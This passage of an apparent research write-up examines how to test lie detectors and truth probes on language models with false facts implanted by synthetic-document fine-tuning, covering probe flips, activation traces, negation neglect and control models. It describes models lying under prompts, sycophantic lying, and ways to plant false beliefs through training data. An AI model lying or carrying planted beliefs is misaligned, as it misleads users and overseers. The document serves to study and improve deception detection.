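In these statements, the prompt still predicts the label. A second set of written-in statements removes this link by placing both answers to every question after each of the 12 prompts, with the same wording for the two copies. This gives 1,920 statements, 480 for each combination of prompt (honest or lying) and answer (honest or dishonest). A detector that responds only to the prompt, or only to whether the answer follows it, therefore gets an AUROC of 0.5.

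After each of the 960 self-generated statements, the experimenter asks the neutral question in a copy of the conversation. If the model failed to lie when prompted, or no longer agrees with the implant afterwards, the statement doesn't belong in the main test. Removing only those statements could leave mostly the deepest implants among the true lies, so it is better to drop any prompt that fails on more than 10% of its statements in any case, together with its counterpart. Dropping one pair leaves 100 statements in each of the eight cases. If no more than 10% fail, the experimenter can remove the individual statements and report how many came from each case.

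The 960 statements come from only 20 topics, so they are not independent tests. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole topics, keeping both copies' statements on each topic together. If the lying prompts work on only some of the topics, adding more prompts won't make up for the missing topics.

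## Testing whether truth probes follow the implanted belief

An experimenter can test what a truth probe follows before asking the model to lie. The experimenter trains the probe to separate ordinary true and false statements, then uses it to score "Cakes bake at 450°F" and "Cakes bake at 350°F" in the 450 model. If the probe classifies 450°F as true and 350°F as false, it is following something that the fine-tuning changed. If it still classifies 350°F as true, either it follows the stored truth or the implant failed. In the 350 model, the probe should classify 350°F as true and 450°F as false.

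### The standard probe

*Believe It or Not* ran this test on Llama 3.3 70B with its 24 false facts. The researchers trained the probe on 200 true and false items made from DBpedia14, which sorts companies, artists, plants and other entities into 14 categories. In each item, the user described an entity, such as a Colombian airline, and offered two categories. The assistant then named one of them, and the item was true if that category was right.

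For each item, the researchers recorded the activations at layer 35, a little under halfway through the model, at the last token of the reply. Call this list of numbers *h*. Logistic regression chooses a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the formula below fits the labels as closely as possible:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe classifies an item as true when *w*·*h* + *b* is positive. The researchers confirmed that the probe also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.

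They then took 40 two-option questions about each implanted fact and appended each option in turn, making one statement that matched the implanted fact and one that matched the reference fact. The implanted belief rate was how often the probe got both statements wrong, classifying the implanted statement as true and the reference statement as false. This rate was high for most facts outside the egregious category.

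The inversion is more informative than a loss of accuracy, because a probe that had stopped working on these subjects would give erratic answers, not consistently reversed ones. Kansas voters rejected the amendment whatever the model was trained on, so a probe that reverses its classification can't be following the facts of the vote or a stored copy of them. In their summary of *Believe It or Not*, the researchers therefore treat a high error rate on implanted facts as a sign that the model genuinely believes them.

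When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice items with ordinary chat answers, the implanted belief rate was more moderate. The original model, which had no implants, also had a high rate on these answers, so the probe had probably transferred badly. This is a problem for lie detection because lies are usually sentences, not the letter of an option. Researchers should always run the same test on the original model, in the format the lie detector will be used on.

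Reporting the two classifications separately also helps. Suppose the probe's score *w*·*h* + *b* is 0.4 for the implanted "450°F" and 1.1 for the reference "350°F". Both scores are positive, so the probe classifies both temperatures as true, but it ranks the reference fact higher. If the scores were swapped, it would rank the implanted fact higher but still classify both as true. The difference between the scores doesn't depend on *b*, so it can show a change in ranking even when a badly placed cut-off leaves both classifications unchanged.

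### Why a system prompt also flips the probe

The standard probe also flipped when the researchers asserted the false fact in a system prompt without changing the weights. But prompted models tended to abandon the fact when warned or challenged, so a flipped probe isn't enough to show a lasting belief.

One explanation is that the probe follows what the model treats as true in its current context. The researchers repeated the probe test with the warning that the model had been fine-tuned on something false. The warning lowered the probe's implanted belief rate more for prompted models than for SDF models, much as it had affected prompted models' answers more. If belief is relative to a context, as Hollinsworth and colleagues define it, the probe could have been right in both tests.

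A less favourable explanation is that the probe follows the answer the prompt calls for. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a clear case in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions about basic science, using activations from the point where the model reads the answer, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse its answers. After this instruction, the probe separated right from wrong answers less well, and after two examples of reversed answers it classified the wrong ones as more factual. Gemma had no reason to revise its belief about whether sound travels through a vacuum, and it needed the right answer in order to reverse it.

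Adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data solved only part of the problem. The retrained probe kept classifying general science questions correctly during long conversations, but its classifications flipped on questions about the conversation's subject. One of these conversations was about chakras and ended with the model describing itself as a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed the conversation from a script, so Gemma hadn't written its side. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. The researchers suggest that the conversation cues the model to play a role and that its representations change to suit the role.

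A lie detector has to work under prompts that tell the model to lie, and those prompts may flip the probe. Suppose that in the 450 model, a probe rates 450°F as more likely to be true under a neutral prompt, but 350°F as more likely under a lying prompt. It will then classify the lie as true. If the lying prompt also flips the probe in the 350 model, and both answers are written in after that prompt, the probe's AUROC as a lie detector would be 0 in both models. A probe that followed the truth would score 0 only in the 450 model. The experimenter should therefore repeat the probe test under each lying prompt, and include ordinary facts to see whether the prompt flips the probe on those as well.

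### Looking for words such as "false"

A Jacobian lens, another way of reading activations, did separate prompted facts from implanted ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used this lens for its count of falsity-related words. The lens estimates how a change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, and uses that estimate to translate the activations into words the model is inclined to produce, whether or not it writes them. Falsity-related words were rare for an SDF model's own implanted fact but still appeared for other false facts, so fine-tuning had not suppressed them everywhere.

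The comparison with prompting has a weakness. The original model doesn't normally go along with a false fact in its prompt, so the researchers had it read text written by a fine-tuned model. Words like "wrong" might appear because the original model would not have written that text. Activations on the prompt alone gave similar results, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

The same researchers also tested how well models distinguish real things from fictional ones by asking whether each of 48 named entities was real. Some of the fictional names were well known, such as Hogwarts, and others were invented, such as "orrenite". Fact-by-fact SDF reduced the gap between the model's answers for real and fictional entities. A probe may therefore flip partly because fine-tuning has made the model worse at distinguishing real from fictional things. An experimenter can check for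 this by testing the probe on facts that the training documents never mention.

### A probe trained to catch implanted falsehoods

The standard probe tests whether implanted facts look true along a direction learned from ordinary facts. *Believe It or Not* also tested whether some other direction would distinguish the implanted falsehoods from truths. It used the "adversarial" probe described earlier, which was trained on layer 15 activations from Llama 3.1 8B for 59 of 60 topics (20 false implants, 20 true implants and 20 untouched facts) and then classified the remaining topic. The training labels marked statements as true or false according to the real facts.

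The adversarial probe correctly classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It wrongly classified as true all the ones about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. It did not classify any of the falsehoods asserted in a prompt as true, so it separated prompting from SDF, which the standard probe had not done.

The researchers warn that a probe may be able to tell two groups of statements apart even if the model believes both, so these results don't establish that the standard probe was wrong and the adversarial one exposed what the model really believed. People may remember what they read in a newspaper differently from what they learned at school and still believe both. The true implants reduce the risk that the probe only detects synthetic training, but the false documents might still differ in tone or vocabulary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves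 Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gives another reason for caution, since SDF leaves information about its subject in the activations even on unrelated text.

The gap between the probes could also come from differences in the experiments. The standard test used a 70-billion-parameter model with one implanted fact at a time, and the training mixed in ordinary web pages. The adversarial test implanted 40 facts in a much smaller model and left out the web pages to save computing power. A fair comparison would run both probes on the same models.

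The misses can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Believe It or Not* describes the missed facts as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, meaning that no single direction in the activations separates the two. But the experiment tried only one layer and looked for a direction that worked across many topics, so another layer or direction might have done better. For events after the cutoff, the probe may have had nothing to find, because the model had never learned what really happened. And with only five events before the cutoff, three misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

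### Hypotheticals and "normalness"

To see what the adversarial probe responded to, the researchers compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into many components, called features, each active on only a small share of text. Researchers can often interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

For this analysis, the researchers trained a new probe on all 60 topics, using the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as its direction. They then compared that direction with each feature's direction and read examples of the 20 closest matches, positive or negative.

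Some of these features were what one would expect from a truth probe. One was active on false claims about geography and history, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada, and counted towards "false". A feature for conspiracy theories also counted towards "false", which fits implanted claims such as the Berlin Wall being a Western hoax. Another was active on labels such as "true" and "false" in classification tasks.

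More surprisingly, a feature for impossible hypotheticals, such as how long a snail would take to go round the moon, also counted towards "false". The model may therefore represent implanted falsehoods somewhat like imagined scenarios. That would be a problem for honesty labels if the model also treated the falsehoods as imaginary when it answered, but the features alone don't show that it does.

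Features for what is normal or conventional counted towards "true". The researchers link this to the words of surprise that were common in the synthetic documents. A probe could use this pattern to detect a claim that the documents had presented as unexpected, even if the model fully believed it. The same features might help explain the misses on events after the cutoff. In the false versions, nothing much had usually happened, so a probe sensitive to normality would tend to classify them as true. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

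The analysis has limits. A feature that points in a similar direction to the probe didn't necessarily drive the probe's classification of any particular fact. The sparse autoencoder was also trained on the original model, so it may have no feature for something the fine-tuning introduced.

### Several kinds of truth

We would expect the two probes to disagree if a model had more than one internal direction for truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that some directions separate true from false in almost every domain, others do so in only one, and many fall in between.

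In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics) transferred well to the others. The same probes failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on two sets of statements in which the usual link between truth and honesty was missing or reversed.

The first of these sets, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, follows a prompt telling the model to "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". True statements count as lies because the user has asked for false ones. A probe that followed truth would therefore have an AUROC near 0, and one that followed the user's expectation would have an AUROC near 1. The measured AUROC was about 0.55, which fits neither. In the other direction, a probe trained on the expectation-inverted statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths,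 so it had partly learned the reverse of truth.

This set only superficially resembles the true lies of an implanted model. The model presumably still believes the set's true statements, so they are not lies if a lie has to be something the speaker disbelieves. The 450 model, by contrast, disbelieves its true lie of "350°F". A probe could fail on the expectation-inverted set and still follow belief.

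Sycophantic lies are closer to real dishonesty. Ying and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again after the user had claimed to be an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, and had named an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the reply a lie. In the honest examples, the user had named the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the user in both the lies and the honest examples.

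Some of those switches may have been sincere. The model changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident or correct, but a person open to persuasion by an expert would also behave this way. Ying and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping only cases where the model had given its original answer a probability above 0.5, or only those where that answer was correct, and got similar results. But a model that gives its answer a probability of 0.6 could still sincerely defer to a professor. The failed probes might have been missing lies, or correctly detecting that the model now accepted the new answer. Implanted facts could help, because the experimenter can check whether the model still relies on the fact elsewhere in the same conversation.

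Ordinary chat training seems to contribute to the failure. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth (except ethics) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the versions of Llama 70B and 8B without chat training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Further training can change how well a probe transfers, so a probe fitted to the original model may not work on the 450 model.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on all of them. Poor transfer between two domains therefore doesn't rule out a shared direction, which weakens the inference from the adversarial probe's misses. The result also means that a probe trained to separate real truths from implanted falsehoods can succeed in a model where the standard probe flips. The model may have both directions, and neither probe's result shows which one it uses to produce its answers.

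A small experiment suggests that a probe can read truth from a direction that the model doesn't use to choose correct answers. On 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along different truth directions and measured the change in its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. Most directions specific to one domain increased the preference slightly, by an average of 0.05 in log-probability. The general direction reduced it by 0.07. The effects are small, but they are a reason not to equate the most general truth direction with the model's belief.

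### What a flipped or unflipped probe can mean

The table sets out the main possibilities for the 450 model, using a probe trained on ordinary facts.

| Probe's classification | If the probe follows belief | Other explanations | What helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450°F true, 350°F false | The implant worked | The probe responds to familiar wording, or to the answer the prompt calls for | Models exposed to a claim without believing it; ordinary facts under lying prompts |
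| 350°F true, 450°F false | The implant failed | The implant worked, but the probe follows stored truth or reacts to something odd about the false documents | Behavioural belief checks; matched true implants |
| Both true or both false | The model is unsure | The cut-off is in the wrong place, or the probe doesn't work on this subject | The difference in scores; the untouched model |

An unflipped probe is informative only if other evidence shows that the implant worked. If the 450 model uses 450°F in code, budgets and recipes and keeps to it after a warning, an unflipped probe is probably following stored truth. With an egregious fact such as the inverse cube law, the model's behaviour is inconsistent, so the same result is weak evidence about the probe.

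A flip in the probe's output is most informative when the original model knew the reference fact well. For events after the training cutoff, the relevant result is how much the probe's output changes from the original model. Even a large change could reflect familiarity with the documents used to implant the fact rather than belief in it.

### Why a probe can't certify its own test

Testing whether a probe follows belief requires evidence from outside the probe, such as the model's behaviour, that each implant worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experimenter has 40 false implants and the probe flips on 24 of them. Perhaps the other 16 implants failed, in which case the probe follows belief on all 40. Or perhaps every implant worked and the probe followed stored truth on those 16, in which case it is right about belief only 60% of the time. If the experimenter treats a flipped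 probe as proof that an implant worked and discards the other 16, the probe scores 24 out of 24 in both cases, so the test can't distinguish them.

Repeatedly adjusting the implanting method until the probe flips has a similar effect, even if no fact is discarded. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the reward for not mentioning the tag likewise made that measure of belief harder to trust.

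Certifying the implants with a different probe may not help much. Two probes with very different weights can still respond to the same thing, because activations barely vary along many of the directions in which the weights differ. Ying and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two probes' weights explained only 56% of the variation in how well one probe did on the other's data. When they adjusted the measure to emphasize directions in which activations vary more, it explained 98%. Experimenters should therefore compare the two probes' scores on the same statements before treating the probes as separate evidence.

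It is safer to choose the probe's layer and cut-off using ordinary facts, then select implanted facts on behavioural evidence alone, and only then run the probe on them. An implanted fact that passes the behavioural checks but doesn't flip the probe's output has to stay in the test, because such cases can show that the probe isn't following belief.

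## Separating belief from traces of the fine-tuning

The document-matching detector reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the 450 and 350 models because their honest statements repeat the fine-tuning documents and their lies contradict them. A real detector could get the same result without seeing the documents, because fine-tuning makes the text of the documents more probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gives "450°F" a probability of 0.02 after the words "Cakes bake at", and the 450 model gives it 0.90. A detector that flags improbable statements will pass the honest "450°F" and catch the lie "350°F". A model should assign a higher probability to what it believes, but it also assigns a high probability to phrases it has memorised. A probe might also respond to how recently the model learned something. *Believe It or Not* cites evidence that activations encode the order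 of a model's training data.

### Traces on unrelated text

Some traces of the fine-tuning show up even on text unrelated to the implanted fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* looked for them in 33 model organisms, 20 of which had false facts implanted by SDF. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the samples to get a mean difference, δ.

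They then interpreted δ in two ways. The first method translates δ into words. For a small Gemma model trained on the false cake facts, the top word was "Culinary". The second method adds a multiple of δ to the model's activations as it writes. With δ added, the same Gemma model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a heading about a cake baking method.

An agent built on GPT-5 used these readings to work out what each model had been trained on. When it also asked the models five questions, it identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the readings did so in 39% of cases, even with fifty questions. A score of at least 4 out of 5 required specific details, and the first agent reached it for only 30% of the models.

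So the traces reveal the subject much more reliably than the claim. *Believe It or Not* found something similar by asking models directly. When the researchers told SDF models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information, the models could sometimes name the implanted subject, but they named it about as often when told that the information was true. The subject was prominent, but apparently not because the models regarded it as false.

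The traces look like overfitting, since leaning towards the documents' shared subject helps the model predict them. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

new activations = P*h*(original) + (I − P)*h*(fine-tuned)

Here P keeps the part of a list of activations that lies along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. The replacement made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the bias towards the fine-tuning subject had hindered those predictions. The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text, but replacing other directions had a similar effect, so that result is weak evidence about δ.

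### What a constant shift does to a detector's score

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same δ to the activations for every statement. A probe that scores lies as *w*·*h* + *b* will then give:

*w*·(*h* + δ) + *b* = (*w*·*h* + *b*) + *w*·δ

Every score from that model moves by *w*·δ. This doesn't change the order of the statements, so the AUROC within the model stays the same. But a cut-off chosen on the original model no longer suits the shifted scores, so balanced accuracy can fall sharply.

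Pooling models causes a different problem, because a shift in scores between models can lower the AUROC. Say a probe scores an honest statement 1 and a lie 2 in one model, and a shift of 2 raises these scores to 3 and 4 in another. The AUROC is 1.0 in each model. In the pooled data, the first model's lie (2) ranks below the second model's honest statement (3), so one of the four pairs of a lie and an honest statement is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.75.

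The shift can also inflate a detector's score. If all the honest statements come from the original model and all the lies from a fine-tuned one, a probe that can't detect lying could still reach an AUROC of 1.0 by detecting the shift. Experimenters should therefore collect both lies and honest statements from every copy of the model, and calculate the AUROC within each copy before averaging.

Real traces vary between tokens and tend to carry less information later in a text. Scoring within each copy also does not correct for traces that differ between statements, such as the higher probability of "450°F".

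### Diluting the training data

Two obvious ways to weaken the traces are to train on fewer documents and to mix in unrelated text. Training on fewer documents works, but it also weakens the belief. *Believe It or Not* found both effects when the number of documents was reduced from 40,000 to 8,000.

Mixing web pages into the training data looked more promising. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* kept the 40,000 documents and added between a tenth as many web pages and twice as many. Even the smallest amount reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts, none of the agents averaged above 2, the score for identifying the subject. The loss of belief varied by model. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text reduced the traces to the level of the original model, but it also reduced belief in the false facts.

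Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that mixing is less dependable. They trained 61 small model organisms to believe eight false facts about baking cakes, favour Italian food, or bring up submarines in military contexts. For each behaviour, they adjusted the training so that every version showed it about equally often, because a model that shows a behaviour more strongly may be easier to interpret for that reason alone.

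The training methods included SDF, imitation of example chats, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. In one variant, the researchers mixed the DPO examples into the developer's original chat training instead of adding them afterwards. They then tried to identify each behaviour with four interpretability tools, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

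With equal amounts of unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The two studies used different models and tools, which could explain the disagreement. Some of the earlier benefit may also have come from weaker implants, as in Llama 3.2 1B. Szablewski and colleagues' matching would have removed that part of the benefit.

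The training method made a large difference even between models that behaved alike, but the ranking of methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. The woven-in version was often among the hardest to read. When the researchers repeated the cake experiments with the documents shuffled, the results changed little, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be due to chance.

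The oracle identified the behaviours less often after distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, than after direct training (16.3% of cases compared with 41.1%). An experimenter could distil the 450 model into a different base model. The new model's training data would be ordinary chat answers, without the synthetic documents' unnatural style. But it might learn only to repeat "450°F", so it would have to pass all the belief checks again.

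Szablewski and colleagues didn't test lie detectors, and their models had only about a billion parameters. Still, if how easily a model can be read depends this much on how it was trained, a lie detector's score could too. If a detector is tested only on SDF models trained on one type of document, its score may partly reflect the training recipe. Repeating the test with a second recipe is probably more useful than adding twenty facts made with the first.

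### Damage to beliefs that nobody meant to change

The model's beliefs about the comparison statements are supposed to stay the same. If it starts to doubt ordinary facts or accept ordinary falsehoods, the labels on those statements become wrong too.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested whether fine-tuned models could still tell real things from invented ones. The researchers matched 24 invented entities with real ones of the same type, for example the made-up mineral orrenite with olivine. They asked whether each was real or fictional, wrote "It is" as the start of the answer, and recorded the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The probability that the model considers the entity *e* real is then:

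p(*e*) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

Reality separation is the average for real entities minus the average for invented ones, so a score of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0 means none.

| Model | Average p(*e*), real entities | Average p(*e*), invented entities | Reality separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF on one fact (mean of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
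| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The whole loss came from the SDF models accepting things that don't exist; they had not begun to doubt real things. Well-known fiction such as Hogwarts was mostly unaffected, with separation falling from 0.992 before SDF to 0.925 after. The prompt-conditioned model may have been less affected because its training also included ordinary chats answered by the original model.

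This rules out some comparison questions. A model that says orrenite is a real mineral is probably lying before fine-tuning, but afterwards it may partly believe the claim. Questions about familiar things, such as whether Paris is in France or Spain, should be safer because they don't require the model to reject something it has never heard of.

All 25 models learned false facts, so the result doesn't show whether documents about true facts would do the same damage. Probing experiments on two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, offer a partial comparison, though they didn't include synthetic documents about true facts. In the 8B model, a truth probe originally gave simple true statements a probability 0.88 higher than simple false ones. After SDF on one of three egregious facts, including the false cake instructions, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two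 collections of ordinary dialogue left it at 0.88 or 0.89, but training on maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content isn't the only possible cause of a smaller gap.

If training on false documents damages a model more than training on true ones, a detector could recognise the 450 model by that general damage. The two-copy plan guards against this because each copy has ten false implants and ten true ones.

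The same experiments measured spillover to other beliefs. In the 3B model, beliefs about unrelated control statements also changed, such as whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. The 8B model's beliefs about the controls changed little, but its related beliefs also updated less consistently. After the cake training, the average probability of related statements rose by 0.27 in the 3B model but fell by 0.02 in the 8B model, although both models had moved towards the implanted claim.

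Each set has only about twenty statements, and the probe may have misread some of the changes. The results are still enough to show that fine-tuning can affect "untouched" facts, which no document mentions. The experimenter should ask the original model and every fine-tuned copy the neutral question about each of these facts, then drop any fact for which the answer has changed.

### Documents seen but not believed

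A detector could match the fine-tuning documents on the subjects they cover and the truth on everything else. Tests with true implants, opposite implants and untouched facts can't reveal this. Revealing it requires a model that was trained on many documents asserting a claim but did not come to believe it.

*Believe It or Not* found that models often come to believe the claims in their training documents even when the documents are labelled as false, so labelling is an unreliable way to produce a model that has seen the claims but doesn't believe them. Later work in 2026 showed that this effect, now known as negation neglect, is very strong. For the later work, researchers invented six claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and surrounded each document with several sentences stating that its contents were false. They then trained a separate copy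 of Qwen3.5-397B on the documents for each claim.

Average belief rose from 2.5% to 88.6% despite the warnings, close to the 92.4% produced by the same documents without them. The model could understand the warnings, since it believed the claims only 15.3% of the time when the labelled documents were in its prompt instead. Fine-tuning on documents that called the claims fictional or very unlikely didn't prevent belief either. Adding the true version of events, including the name of the real winner, reduced belief to 39.9%, which is too high for a control and too low for an implanted belief.

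Putting the denial inside the claim worked. When the documents said that Sheeran did *not* win, or treated his victory as a myth, belief was 0% and 7% for the two claims tested. An experimenter could therefore train a "denial model" on documents that mention 450°F but deny that cakes bake at that temperature. Like the 450 model, it would have seen "450°F" thousands of times, but it should still believe that cakes bake at 350°F.

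Researchers can also pair the denial model with a model trained on documents that assert 450°F and carry separate warnings. Both sets of documents would be full of "450°F" and words like "false", but the two models should hold opposite beliefs. A detector that responds only to familiar words would give the same scores on both models, so its AUROC over the pair would be 0.5. Nobody seems to have tried this with a lie detector.

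The denial model has a limitation, because it believes what its documents claim. A detector that follows their meaning will still get its statements right. Catching that detector takes a rejected implant, meaning a model whose documents assert 450°F but which still believes 350°F. There are three possible sources:

- **Implants that failed.** Some egregious facts may fail every belief check despite thousands of documents. The rule for admitting implants can be reversed, so that at least 90% of the answers on each check must agree with the reference fact. The gravity model wouldn't qualify because it uses the false law in physics problems.
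- **Mixed documents.** Training on equal numbers of documents that assert a claim and documents that deny it within the sentence reportedly left almost no belief in the more egregious claims. The result is informal, and the denials mean that the documents as a whole no longer favour the claim.
- **Pretence.** The model that *Believe It or Not* prompted to pretend passed direct questions but did badly once told to scrutinise its reasoning. Training on conversations that begin with an instruction to pretend might give a model plenty of practice at asserting the claim without believing it. The experimenter would have to confirm that the model drops the claim when the instruction is absent.

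The next table gives the AUROC of five idealised detectors on each kind of case, assuming every model believes what it is supposed to. "Familiar wording" flags whichever answer appeared less often in recent training. "Reversed truth" flags false statements about ordinary subjects but true statements about subjects the documents cover.

| Detector | Untouched facts | 450 model | 350 model | Denial model | Rejected implant |
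|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Truth | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Familiar wording | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed truth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Documents on their subjects, truth elsewhere | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The false implant exposes a detector that follows truth, and the true implant exposes one that reverses truth on trained subjects. Untouched facts expose a detector that responds only to the recent training data. The denial model more clearly exposes a detector that responds to familiar wording, which scores 0 there instead of 0.5. Only the rejected implant exposes the last detector. Diluting the training data has no column because it weakens some traces but doesn't show what a detector follows.

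The rejected implant is also the control with the least certain labels. A model trained on thousands of documents supporting a claim may well partly believe it, even if it rejects the claim under questioning. If all the rejected facts are highly implausible and all the accepted ones are plausible, a detector might respond to plausibility rather than to belief. It would be better to compare a model that accepts a fact with one that rejects the same fact, for example because it was trained on mixed documents.

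### Testing the detector on facts from pretraining

A detector that passes tests on implanted facts must also catch lies about facts the model learned in pretraining, since those are most of what a model knows. The original model is the best one to test this on because it has no traces of SDF. The prompts and the form of the questions should stay the same, so that a drop in the score doesn't just reflect harder questions.

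The reverse test matters too. A detector developed on ordinary facts should work on implanted ones, and it should go on working on ordinary facts in the fine-tuned copies. These are the main patterns that could result:

| Ordinary facts, original model | Ordinary facts, fine-tuned copies | True implants | False implants | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | The detector follows belief, or documents on their subjects and truth elsewhere |
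| High | High | High | Near 0 | It follows truth, or the false implants failed |
| High | High | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | It doesn't work on newly trained beliefs |
| High | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The fine-tuning disrupted it |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | High | High | It follows traces of the documents |

The last row describes a failure that implanted facts make possible. A probe trained on lies from the 450 and 350 models might learn to detect conflict with recent training instead of lying. It would then score very well on new implanted topics but be useless on an ordinary model, and testing it on more implants made the same way would never reveal the problem.

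The third row is harder to interpret. It could mean that the model stores new beliefs differently from old ones. In that case, the implants are poor stand-ins for pretraining knowledge, and the detector may be fine for ordinary use. It could also mean that the detector depends on something other than belief, such as how well established a fact is. Testing the detector on implants made with a second training recipe would help. If it works on those, the problem was probably the first recipe.

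Small gaps need less explanation, because a few failed implants would lower even a perfect detector's score.

Success on ordinary facts is also ambiguous. The model's beliefs about them are nearly always true, so a detector could be tracking either belief or truth. The original model's own mistakes separate the two without any synthetic documents. If the model firmly believes the wrong date for a battle, for example, it lies by giving the right one. To find enough of these mistakes, the experimenter would have to search many questions and run the same belief checks on each candidate as on an implanted fact. A detector that handles implanted facts correctly but scores near 0 on these mistakes is probably tracking the synthetic documents on the implanted facts and the truth on the mistakes.
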